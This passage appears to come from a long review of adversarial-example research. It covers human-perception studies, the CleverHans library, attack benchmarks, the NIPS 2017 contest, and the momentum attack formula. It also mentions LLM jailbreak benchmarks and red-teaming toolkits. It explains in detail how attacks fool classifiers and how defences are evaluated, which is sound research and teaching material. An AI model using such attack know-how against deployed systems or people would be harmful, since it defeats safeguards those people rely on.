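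Even when the right answer was available, average accuracy was also significantly lower on adversarial pictures than on clean ones. It was lower than on flipped pictures too, with p < 0.001 for the pets and vegetables groups and p = 0.05 for the hazard group. A p-value of 0.05 means that if adversarial and flipped pictures were equally hard, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twenty.

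Another way to analyze the same data is to count the subjects who did worse on adversarial pictures. Most of the 38 subjects took part in more than one group.

| Group | Subjects | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than on flipped pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Hazard | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Vegetables | 32 | 21 | 23 |

If the perturbation made no difference, about half the subjects in each row should do worse. The 29 out of 35 for clean pets is far from half. The comparison with flipped pictures is less clear. If each subject's result were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 22 out of 35, or 16 out of 24, would occur about one time in six. Only the 23 out of 32 for vegetables would be rare, occurring about one time in fifty.

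The small p-value for pets comes from averaging over all the trials, which uses more information than counting subjects. But this average gives more weight to people who completed more trials, and some completed over six times as many as others. Still, all three counts show a difference in the same direction. The evidence that adversarial pictures are harder than clean ones is therefore strong, and the evidence that they are harder than flipped ones is good but less consistent.

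Elsayed and colleagues point out in their slides that people remained much harder to fool than the models, even at these speeds. The test models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to well below 20%, while many subjects showed no drop compared with flipped pictures.

### Response times

When shown pictures from neither class, subjects answered fastest in the hazard group, where the bias was strongest, and slowest in the vegetables group, where it was weakest. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that a successful perturbation made people more confident. They report a correlation of −1 between response time and bias, but this is based on only three groups, which differ in many other ways, and people may react faster to snakes than to cabbages regardless of the perturbation.

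A comparison of quick and slow answers within the groups is more convincing. The bias towards the target was clear among the quick answers but not among the slow ones.

When the right answer was available, the pattern seemed to reverse. Subjects in every group responded more slowly to adversarial pictures than to clean or flipped ones, although only two of these differences were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that an altered picture of a cat contains evidence for both "cat" and "dog", and the conflict slows people down, while an altered picture of an airplane contains evidence for only one of the two answers. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

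### Did the pictures really change class?

If an alteration turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, someone who answers "dog" has made no mistake. This problem is more serious when testing people than when testing models, because researchers normally use human judgement to decide what a picture shows. In the earlier version of their paper, Elsayed and colleagues admit that the toaster patch may look like a toaster because it is getting closer to fooling people, or just because it is getting closer to a real picture of a toaster.

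For their own pictures, the researchers reply that people with unlimited time generally still give the original answer, so they treat the unhurried answer as correct and the hurried one as a mistake. In their example, a picture of a spider, four of the six subjects who glimpsed the adversarial version called it a snake, compared with one of the four who glimpsed the clean version. In a later survey, none of the 13 people who looked at the adversarial version for as long as they liked called it a snake.

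The reply is reasonable, and the spider fits it well, but one picture and a handful of people are too few to establish it for the whole set. The earlier version also opens with a picture of a cat that looks like a dog even after long viewing, so by the researchers' own standard it may well have changed class. They did not use that picture in the experiment, and they note that the original cat already looked rather like a dog.

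Elsayed and colleagues define the correct answer as the one people give without a time limit, so their method cannot test whether a picture fools people who have unlimited time. They accept this and say that future work on such viewers will need another way to decide what a picture shows.

Another reviewer objected that cats and dogs look alike in a brief glimpse, which might explain the results. Resemblance would cause mistakes, but it cannot easily explain why people favoured the targeted answer. Of the pictures that showed neither animal, half targeted one answer and half the other, so confusion between cats and dogs should have produced an even split. The same reviewer noted that people do not usually have a time limit, which is a fair point about the result's practical importance.

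### The researchers' interpretation

The results show that some of the features that influence image networks also influence people. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that the boundaries between classes are "strikingly similar" in the networks and in human vision. That is a strong description, given that the same pictures fooled the networks almost every time and affected people much less.

The researchers looked informally at how the perturbations had changed the pictures. Some broke up the edges of objects, while others sharpened edges, changed textures or altered dark areas, where a small change is easier to see. The researchers also suspected that the retinal layer and the use of many models were both important. Their evidence was a series of altered images of one cat, which looked less like a dog when they removed the layer or used fewer models. They did not test this comparison on subjects,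 so the experiment does not show which of the two mattered, or whether either was necessary.

The team also asked why extra time helps people. One possibility is that feedback in the brain corrects the error, in which case similar connections might make models more robust. Another is that unhurried people are just as vulnerable, but to different images that attacks on feedforward networks do not find. A simpler explanation is that a longer look gives people more information, because they can move their eyes and see every part of the picture sharply. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities because changing the viewing time changes all of these factors at once.

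Elsayed and colleagues warn that someone might alter a photograph of a politician to make the politician seem unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy, and so affect an election. This is the paper's most widely relevant claim, but it has the least evidence, and the experiments did not test it. Subjects named animals and vegetables after a glimpse, whereas voters judge a person's character and can look at a photograph for as long as they like. The results make the idea worth testing, but they don't show whether such an effect exists or how large it would be.

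Some of the same researchers later studied subtler image changes in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). Sohl-Dickstein discussed the danger of manipulation again in a talk called *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*.

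## What have later experiments on people shown?

Later experiments have confirmed that perturbations designed to fool neural networks can also influence people, even when people look at the images for as long as they like. Perturbations designed for ordinary networks barely affect people, but those designed for adversarially trained networks can make a picture of a dog look like a different animal.

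### Small changes and unlimited time

All seven researchers from the 2018 study also worked on the follow-up by Veerabadran and colleagues, which begins with a weakness of the original, that the large perturbations might have hidden parts of the picture people needed. To check this, the team gave 50 new people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. They still made mistakes on 13.5% of the adversarial pictures, compared with 8.9% of those with flipped perturbations. The team accepts that such damage may explain some of the 2018 drop in accuracy. It does not undermine the 2018 finding that people were biased towards the targeted answer when the picture belonged to neither class.

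In the new experiments, people saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Both pictures stayed on the screen until the person answered. The size of the alteration, ε, was 2, 4, 8 or 16. The last column combines all four sizes and gives a 95% confidence interval.

| The two pictures (example) | Question | People | Chose the picture the attack favoured |
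|---|---|---|---|
| A cat, altered to seem more or less like a cat to networks | Which is more like a cat? | 389 | 53–55% |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation flipped left to right | Which is more like a cat? | 396 | 55–57% |
| An omelette altered towards "cat", and the same omelette altered towards "truck" | Which is more like a cat? (or a truck, in other trials) | 389 | 55–57% |

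Each design has a weakness. An attack might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture, and people comparing an adversarial picture with a flipped one might choose whichever looks more distorted. Neither explanation accounts for the omelette results, because people's choices between the same two pictures changed with the question. But the question sounds like nonsense, so people may have interpreted it in different ways.

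The effect is reliable but very small. At ε = 2, people choosing between pictures like the omelettes made the choice the attack favored on 52% of trials. A network that the team had not used to make the pictures did so on 85.3%. If every choice were either a response to the perturbation or a random guess between the two pictures, people would have responded to the perturbation on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%.

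In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report that people typically felt their choices were arbitrary. When people named the object in a single picture, they made few mistakes even at ε = 16. The perturbations therefore biased a forced choice without changing what people recognised. These experiments give better support to the 2018 claim that perturbations push people towards the attacker's target, and show that the effect does not depend on showing the images only briefly.

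The follow-up also suggests that the effect does not depend on networks being built like the brain. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network, whose design borrows from the visual cortex, with a self-attention network, which processes an image in patches that can all exchange information. Perturbations from both networks biased people's judgments. When people compared the two kinds directly, they more often judged the self-attention version closer to the target class, possibly because its perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely. The researchers conclude that people and networks respond to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

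The 2018 warning about photographs of politicians remains untested. The researchers say an attack might make a politician look slightly more like a cat, but they leave open whether one could make the politician look more trustworthy.

### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Researchers found much stronger effects on people when they made the images by attacking networks trained to resist attacks. For *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used several versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and the others adversarially trained to different degrees. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for a fifth of a second with no mask afterwards, and asked them to choose among nine animal categories.

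They limited the perturbation δ by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

‖δ‖₂ ≤ 30

Each picture contains 150,528 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. If the attack used the full L2 limit of 30 and changed every value equally, each would change by 30/√150,528, or about 0.077, which is roughly 20 levels out of 255. The limit also allows some values to change more than others. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 in L2 distance, and random changes of up to 30 do not stop people from recognising a picture.

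With this budget, perturbations from the ordinary network had very little effect on people. Perturbations from a network trained to resist changes of up to 3 had a much larger effect, and about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture of the target animal, within the same budget, had no such effect.

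Adversarial training probably makes the difference because it teaches a network to ignore faint patterns, so an attack on that network has to change features that people also use. People were still harder to mislead than the networks. To produce the same error rate, a change had to be about twice as large for people as for a second network with the same training.

Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Work in 2018 had left open whether people recover from an attack when they have longer to look. With these pictures they mostly did not, at least within 800 milliseconds. But, as with the 2018 pictures, some may really have changed class, so a changed answer is not always a mistake.

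In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of perturbation to help people recognise animals more accurately. They altered pictures to make an adversarially trained network more confident of the correct class. Standard adjustments to lighting and contrast did not help.

They also used altered pictures to teach beginners to identify moth species, skin lesions and abnormal colon tissue. In one altered moth picture, for example, the distinctive wing spots were larger. On unaltered test pictures, the accuracy of the group taught with altered pictures exceeded chance by a margin 33% to 72% larger than the control group's. That group also saw easier pictures first, so the alterations may not explain the whole difference.

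*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) also links adversarial training to human perception. In its experiment, people and networks classified the same artificially altered images. Accuracy rose and fell with human accuracy for every adversarially trained network, but for only some of the ordinary networks.

### How accurate can a model be expected to be?

Robustness tests treat an altered picture's original label as correct. If some attacks change what people see, these tests can mark a model wrong for giving the same answer as a person.

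Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined this problem with the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained a model that classified 73.71% of 10,000 test pictures correctly under attack with ε = 8, a record at the time. Three members of the team then classified the 2,629 altered pictures that the model had got wrong. On average, they gave the original label to about 1,675 of them. If people would also have been right about all the pictures that the model classified correctly, human accuracy on the whole set would be

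(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. They counted a picture as valid if one person had labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if any two of four judges, one of them GPT-4, had labelled it correctly. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Many of the other invalid pictures showed no clear object.

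| | All pictures | Without the invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |

To score 100% on the full test, a model would have to apply the label "horse" to pictures that no longer look like horses. On these figures, about 90% is a more reasonable target. The team separately predicted from the results of many training runs that robust accuracy on this test would level off at about 90%.

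The exact ceiling is uncertain. All three people belonged to the research team, and they also got some of the clean pictures wrong, so the attack did not cause all their mistakes. The attack would also produce different pictures for a different model. Still, 727 doubtful labels are too many to ignore, and the model did much worse than people even with those labels excluded.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also reports an informal example from a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university. The audience looked at two pictures altered by at most 8 levels, chose from a short list of classes, and made the same mistakes as the model.

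### Do people have adversarial examples?

The answer depends partly on how an adversarial example is defined. OpenAI's definition, which Elsayed and colleagues followed in 2018, puts no limit on the size of the change. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) argue for a stricter definition, under which people are vulnerable in the way networks are only if an attacker can take any picture and make people see any chosen class with only a tiny change. Pictures that are ambiguous or hard to recognise would not count, nor would visual illusions, which work only with particular images.

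Their example is a photograph of bananas. They made an ordinary ResNet-50 label it a crocodile by changing each pixel value by at most 1% of its range, or about 2.5 levels. They believe no change of this size could make a person see a crocodile, and call this the crocodile conjecture. They also describe an experiment that would prove them wrong. The table compares that experiment's conditions with those of the human studies.

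| | Crocodile test | Elsayed and colleagues, 2018 | Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest change | Gaziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of change, in levels | At most 2.5 | At most 32, or 40 for pictures from neither class | At most 2 | About 20 if spread evenly |
| Viewing time | At least 100–200 ms | 63–71 ms | Unlimited | 200 ms |
| Task | Name the object: banana or crocodile | Name the object, from two similar classes | Pick the picture more like a given class | Name the animal, from nine |

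None of these experiments meets all the conditions. Gaziv and colleagues could aim at any of the other eight animals and gave people enough time, but their changes were about eight times too large. Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest changes were small enough, but people still recognised the original object. These results therefore don't refute the conjecture, but the lack of a successful attack is weak evidence that none exists. Researchers don't have a person's gradients, so they can only test perturbations designed for something else.

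Wichmann and Geirhos also object to how others have used the 2018 study. People classified its clean pictures correctly only about 75% of the time, and the classes in each pair were similar. Wichmann and Geirhos accept that this design was sensible for detecting a small effect, but say the results do not show that people have adversarial examples. That is fair under their definition, but the broader definition still covers the 2018 pictures, so the disagreement is partly about how to define the term.

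### Can people guess what a network will answer?

People can often do better than chance at guessing how a network labelled an adversarial image, but this is a different ability from being fooled by the image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 strange patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects. For each pattern, people saw the network's label beside a random one and guessed which the network had chosen. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

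In a harder version, people chose from all 48 labels, and 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Chance would produce one match in 48, so two matches were enough for a person to count as agreeing. The published reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculates that 45% of blindfolded people would have passed by this measure. On average, people matched the network on about 10% of the images, which is well above the chance level of 2% but far from general agreement.

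The reply also tested whether people were relying on superficial clues such as colour. The network had labelled one pattern, a bright orange curve, "volcano". If the alternatives are random, "volcano" may be the only label that suggests something orange. The researchers chose "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, which can also contain an orange curve. They did the same for nine other images.

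| Wrong labels offered | Agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.8% | 25% |
| Chosen to share a visible feature | 28.5% | 25% |

Agreement also depended on the choice of image, and could fall below chance when the researchers used different patterns that the same method had produced for the same classes. These results seriously weaken the claim that people and networks interpret such patterns alike. Some visible features suggest the network's answer to people, but usually not enough for them to identify it.

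### Do people and robust networks draw the same boundaries?

The newest experiment suggests that adversarially trained classifiers do not necessarily categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two such classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers with no time limit. Because the pictures were new rather than slightly altered photographs, the study tests where the boundaries between classes lie, not whether small changes fool people.

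Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target it, where chance is 50%. Other people's answers predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The classifiers' scores are less striking than they look, because they had to average 50%. Whenever a person agreed with one classifier in a pair, they disagreed with the other. One classifier could still have matched people well at the expense of the others, but none did.

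A test on 17 other adversarially trained models avoids this problem, because the researchers had not used them to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. More robust models were not noticeably closer to people.

The 2018 claim that the two sets of boundaries are "strikingly similar" now looks too strong. Adversarially trained networks share enough with human vision to guide image changes that people notice and respond to, but they still classify many pictures differently from people, even when people agree with each other.

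## What did the CleverHans library standardise?

CleverHans gave researchers common code for attacks and adversarial training, and common rules for reporting results. Suppose a laboratory trains a model to resist attacks, writes its own version of the fast gradient sign method, and finds that the model still classifies 80% of the altered images correctly. The score alone doesn't show whether the model is robust or the attack code contains a mistake. Readers also can't compare it with another laboratory's 60%, because that laboratory may have written a better attack. If both laboratories use the same code, their scores are comparable, although the attack may still be weak.

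### From OpenAI to Toronto

CleverHans is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions. He had learned to read people's reactions, and he failed when he couldn't see their faces. A model can likewise score well on ordinary test images without having learned the task. The documentation for version 1.0.0 credits the comparison to Bob Sturm, who had asked whether music recognition software was a "horse" in this sense.

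Goodfellow and Papernot created the library together, as they explain in *Breaking things is easy* (2016). Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, dates the public code repository to 15 September 2016. Version 1.0.0 had four contributors. The code was first on OpenAI's GitHub page, and the description of the developers' mailing list, *cleverhans dev* on Google Groups, still gives that address. By 2018 the developers were linking to the page of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software.

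The library has had 130 code contributors, though Goodfellow and Papernot made about half of the 2,476 recorded changes. Other contributors include Kurakin, from the printed-image study, and Tom Brown and Aurko Roy, from the patch paper. Papernot now leads CleverHans Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. The lab is named after the library, as its *Our mission* describes, and maintains it.

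CleverHans has had little maintenance recently. The latest version, 4.0.0, dates from 24 July 2021, according to Snyk. It added full support for PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow 2, and dropped TensorFlow 1. The repository last changed in April 2024, and Ecosyste.ms figures from early 2026 show no changes in the previous year, although the project's introduction still describes "continual development". The maintainers' listed test setup uses Python 3.6, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2021. People were still downloading the library about 1,700 times a month, but it is no longer a source of new attacks.

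### How version 2.1.0 worked

To use version 2.1.0, released in June 2018, a researcher first put the model inside a wrapper, a short piece of code that let every attack get the model's outputs in the same way. An attack could use the class probabilities or the logits, the raw scores from which the model calculates them. The choice matters because when a model is almost certain of its answer, the slope of the loss calculated from the probabilities can round to zero, while the logits may still show which way to change the picture.

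The wrapper could include input preprocessing as well as the network. In October 2018 a user asked on the mailing list how to attack a model that preprocesses its input, and was advised to put that step inside the wrapped model. Otherwise the attack would target a different system from the one in use.

Each attack took a wrapped model and had the same main command, "generate". The researcher supplied images and settings such as ε and got altered images back, so switching to another attack meant changing only a line or two. In the original TensorFlow, a program first described a calculation and then ran it. "Generate" added the attack to that description, so adversarial training could create new altered images as part of the same calculation. Training weighted clean and altered images equally, as in the 2014 method.

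The attacks fall into five groups.

| Idea | Attack | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Fast gradient sign method | The single-step attack of 2014 |
| | Virtual adversarial method | Looks for the small change that most alters the model's output, without needing the correct label |
| Many steps | Basic iterative method | The small-step attack from the printing experiment |
| | Projected gradient descent (PGD) | The same attack from a random starting point |
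| | Momentum iterative method | The basic iterative method with momentum |
| | Fast feature adversaries | Makes the network's internal response resemble its response to another image |
| Optimisation | L-BFGS | The slow search of 2013 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | Trades off the L2 size of the change against the wrong class's lead in score |
| | Elastic net | Adds an L1 penalty, which tends to leave more pixels unchanged |
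| | DeepFool | Treats the model as linear near the image and steps towards the nearest class boundary, repeating as needed |
| Few pixels | Saliency map method | Uses the slopes to find the most influential pixels and changes only those |
| No gradients | SPSA | Estimates a direction by comparing the outputs for randomly altered copies of the image |

This version added SPSA, which was useful because a defence that hides or scrambles the gradient can stop the other attacks without removing the model's errors.

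### Version numbers and reporting rules

A CleverHans version number has three parts. In most software, the first goes up only when an update may break programs written for the old version. CleverHans also required it to go up when a bug fix changed benchmark results. Without this rule, someone could install what looked like a minor update and get a lower score for the same model, with no warning that the attack had changed.

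According to the release notes for version 3.0.0, which Safety CLI reproduces, many attacks had become stronger, so results from 2.x should not be compared with results from 3.x. A defence that kept 70% accuracy under version 2.1.0 might therefore be weaker than one that kept 60% under version 3.0.0.

The rule works only if the maintainers notice that a fix affects results. Version 3.0.1 corrected a bug in PGD's ε setting, but they raised only the last part of the version number, which followed the rule only if the bug had not affected benchmark scores.

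The maintainers also asked researchers reporting a result to state the CleverHans version, the attack, and every setting that affected how the attack ran. Researchers were to use the latest version unless they were comparing their result with an earlier paper, in which case they should use that paper's version. The sample report in the documentation gives a model's accuracy as 71.3% against the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Anyone with the model and the test images could repeat such a test, but the fast gradient sign method is a one-step attack, so the result would reveal little about the model's accuracy against stronger attacks.

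### Does a high score show that a model is robust?

High accuracy against a CleverHans attack does not prove that a defence is strong, although Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) wrote in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that it "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". Earlier in the same article, they explain that a model can resist the fast gradient sign method and still fail against attacks that need more computation. Testing can establish a lower bound on the number of inputs a model fails on, but security requires an upper bound.

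Suppose a model classifies 100 clean images correctly. The fast method fools it on 20 of them, and the basic iterative method on 45, including 18 of those 20. Together they fool it on 20 + 45 − 18 = 47 images, so its true accuracy under attack is at most 53%. Failed attacks can't prove that the remaining images are safe, however many are tried. A third attack might fool the model on 90 images and lower that limit to 10% or less.

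Low scores are much more reliable. If an attack stays within ε and the image's correct label doesn't change, every error it causes is real, even if the attack is badly coded. Researchers could therefore use CleverHans to show that a defence was weak, but not that it was strong.

A published set of attacks also gives the defender an unrealistic advantage. Goodfellow later described the problem as a game in which the order of moves matters. If the attacker moves first, as happens with a fixed library, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. Defending is extremely difficult when the defender moves first, because the attacker can study the defence and design an attack for it.

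In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini, one of the largest contributors to CleverHans, objects to comparing a defence that is 90% effective against fixed attacks with one that is 10% effective against attacks adapted to it, because the two figures come from different tests. The second defence may well be better. Researchers have since broken many published defences with adapted attacks.

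Shared code can also spread a mistake to everyone who uses it. An iterative attack may find an image that fools the model at step 30, then move past it and end at step 50 with an image the model classifies correctly. It should return the image from step 30. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in CleverHans 4.0.0 returned the last image instead, and counted such cases as failed attacks. Three other popular libraries, Foolbox, ART and Torchattacks, had the same fault. Every defence tested with this code may have scored too high, and retesting with another of these libraries would not have revealed the error.

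Pintor and colleagues devised six automatic checks for problems like this one. One check detects attacks that succeeded along the way but returned a failure, and another detects attacks that stopped while they were still making progress. A third removes the limit on how much the attack can change the picture. The attacker could then replace the picture with one from another class, so an attack that still fails must be faulty or stuck. The researchers stress that passing all six checks does not prove that a model is robust, because a stronger attack may still exist.

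### What other libraries and benchmarks added

Later projects addressed different gaps in CleverHans. Foolbox and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) are also libraries, AutoAttack is a ready-made test, and RobustBench is a public ranking of models.

| Tool | What it added |
|---|---|
| Foolbox | Many attacks that need only the model's final answer; version 3 runs directly in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX |
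| ART | Attacks that tamper with training data, copy a model or extract information about its training data |
| AutoAttack | Four complementary attacks in one test, with no settings for the researcher to tune |
| RobustBench | One test and one ranking for many published models |

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. Three use gradients, and the fourth makes random changes and keeps those that help. Fixing the attacks in advance prevents researchers from choosing a weak attack or too few steps, but the fixed attacks could still fail on models that aren't robust. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) therefore excludes from its ranking models that generally have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation while classifying. These exclusions make the ranking more trustworthy, but it provides no information about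 how robust the excluded defences are.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested the attacks themselves. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, from six libraries and from the inventors' own code, and gave each the same computing budget. For each one, they plotted the model's accuracy as ε rises and measured the area A under the curve. A stronger attack lowers accuracy sooner and leaves a smaller area. Its score is

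optimality = (c · ε₀ − A) / (c · ε₀ − A*)

Here c is the accuracy on clean images, and A* is the area left by the best result any attack found for each image. The limit ε₀ is the smallest at which these best results fool the model on every image. If c = 0.9, ε₀ = 10, A* = 3 and A = 4.5, the score is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%.

Different implementations of the same attack could score very differently. On CIFAR-10 with an L1 limit, the APGD attack scored 90.9% in the library AdvLib and only 26% in ART. ART restarts the attack five times by default, which used up the budget before it could try smaller changes, so the gap might be smaller with more computing time. On ImageNet with an L∞ limit, even the inventors' own APGD code scored 39.1%, compared with 97% for AdvLib's version, which used a different loss.

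CleverHans's attacks did not consistently rank among the best. Its fast gradient sign method scored roughly 63% on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit, about the same as the versions in four other libraries, while the best attack scored 97.6%. The weakness here comes from the method's use of a single step, so more careful coding cannot fix it.

### The tools in use now

For image classifiers, AutoAttack and RobustBench have largely replaced CleverHans as a common test, and AttackBench has an online ranking that helps researchers choose attack code. AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks, while *BlackboxBench* (2023) covers black-box attacks, including 30 that rely on transfer. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn against using library code without checking it, particularly for systems that must meet legal standards such as the EU AI Act's robustness requirements.

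The closest equivalents for language models are HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, which provide fixed lists of harmful requests and standard ways of testing attacks and judging the replies. Microsoft's PyRIT and Nvidia's garak are closer to CleverHans in form, as toolkits for running many attacks on a model. Scoring is harder than with image classifiers, whose answers can be compared with the correct label, because a judge has to decide whether a chatbot's reply provides the harmful help requested. The judge is usually another language model, so a misleading score can come from poor judging as well as from a weak attack.

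## What happened when attacks met defences at NIPS 2017?

The best defences did very well on average, but each of them failed badly against at least one attack. Google Brain organised the contest for the 2017 meeting of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The final round tested 156 attacks against 107 defences. The winning defence classified 95.3% of the adversarial images correctly overall, but only 11.8% of those from the attack that worked best against it.

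The organisers wanted a harder test than researchers can give their own work. Researchers who test their own defence cannot foresee every attack, and those who test their own attack may get a high success rate only because they built a poor copy of the defence. In a contest, independent teams have a reason to break each other's programs. Kurakin and colleagues describe this kind of test as less conclusive than a mathematical proof, but much closer to a real attack than a defender's own tests.

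### Three tracks and a time limit

In the non-targeted track, teams submitted a program that altered images so that unknown classifiers would mislabel them. In the targeted track, the program had to make the classifiers give the wrong label that the organisers supplied for each image. In the defence track, teams submitted a classifier. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) counts 107 teams with 187 people in the defence track, 91 teams in the non-targeted track and 65 in the targeted track. The attacks were black-box in the strictest sense, since attackers could neither see the defences nor send them trial images.

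Teams might have tuned their programs to ImageNet's public photographs, so the organisers collected pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset. They labelled these with a trained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave the teams 1,000 pictures for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final. Using a classifier to label the pictures probably favoured easy ones. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, found that Inception v3 misclassified only 3.1% of the development pictures, compared with 21.2% of ImageNet's validation images. The attacks therefore caused most of the errors in the contest.

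The organisers ran every program themselves in batches of 100 images, with a limit of 500 seconds per batch. For each batch they picked ε, the most an attack could change any pixel value, at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. They told the attack the value and clipped any larger change. The time limit mattered a great deal because an iterative attack on many models at once needs many slow gradient calculations. The winning non-targeted attack took 423 seconds per batch.

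Kaggle, a website for data science contests, hosted the leaderboard and collected the programs. The organisers ran them on 100 Google cloud machines, isolated from the rest of the system in case the code was malicious. They announced the contest in May 2017 and opened it in early July. Three optional practice rounds followed on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September, and the final deadline was 1 October.

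### How the scoring worked

A defence earned one point for each altered image it labelled correctly. Its score was

score of defence d = 1/(|A| · N) · Σₐ Σₖ [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

Here |A| is the number of attacks, N is the number of images, a(Iₖ) is image k after attack a, and yₖ is the correct label. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. A non-targeted attack earned a point for each wrong label:

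score of attack a = 1/(|D| · N) · Σ_d Σₖ [ d(a(Iₖ)) ≠ yₖ ]

where |D| is the number of defences. A targeted attack earned the point only if the defence gave the assigned wrong label. After the contest the organisers also calculated a worst score, which for a defence is its accuracy against the one attack that hurt it most. This had no effect on the ranking.

Suppose three non-targeted attacks each alter the same 100 images, and two defences label them. The table shows how many images each defence gets right.

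| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 98 | 97 | 15 | 210/300 = 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Defence 2 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 195/300 = 0.65 | 0.60 |

Defence 1 wins, although the third attack fools it on 85 of 100 images. That attack fools the two defences 85 + 40 = 125 times in 200 tries, so it scores 0.625, while the other two attacks score 0.16 and 0.19.

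The published results show roughly how many programs counted in the final. The winning defence earned 691,044 points and a score of 0.953164. Dividing the points by the score gives 725,000 trials, or 145 attacks on 5,000 images, although teams had entered 156 attacks. The same calculation for the winning attack gives 525,000 trials, or 105 of the 107 defences. Kurakin and colleagues do not state these totals. The missing programs were probably left out because, under the rules, a program that crashed or ran out of time on any image did not count in its opponents' scores.

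### The winning attack added momentum

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its attack was a modified version of the basic iterative method from the printing experiment. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) starts from a trade-off between two older attacks. The fast gradient sign method transfers fairly well to other models but often fails on the model the attacker has. The basic iterative method almost always fools that model, but its images fit the model's peculiarities so closely that they often fail on others.

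Their remedy was to let each step depend on all the earlier gradients as well as the current one:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓ J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

The running total g starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous total to keep at each step. The team used μ = 1, which adds up all the gradients, and took ten steps of size α = ε/10.

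Suppose one pixel's share of the gradient is 0.5 at the first step, −0.2 at the second and 0.4 at the third. The basic method brightens the pixel, darkens it and brightens it again. The momentum method follows the running total, which is 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.7, so it brightens the pixel at all three steps despite the reversal at the second.

Dong and colleagues made adversarial images with Inception v3 at ε = 16 and tested them on other models. The table shows how often each attack caused an error.

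| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 72.3% | 28.2% | 4.8% |
| Basic iterative | 100% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 7.8% |

Momentum doubled the iterative attack's success on Inception v4 without weakening it on Inception v3. Dong and colleagues think steadier steps keep the image from getting stuck on quirks of one model. They also mention a simpler possibility, that momentum makes the total change larger because pixel values keep moving in the same direction. Both effects could contribute.

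Momentum alone hardly affected the adversarially trained model, so the team attacked several models together. They combined the models' logits:

l(x) = w₁ · l₁(x) + … + w_K · l_K(x)

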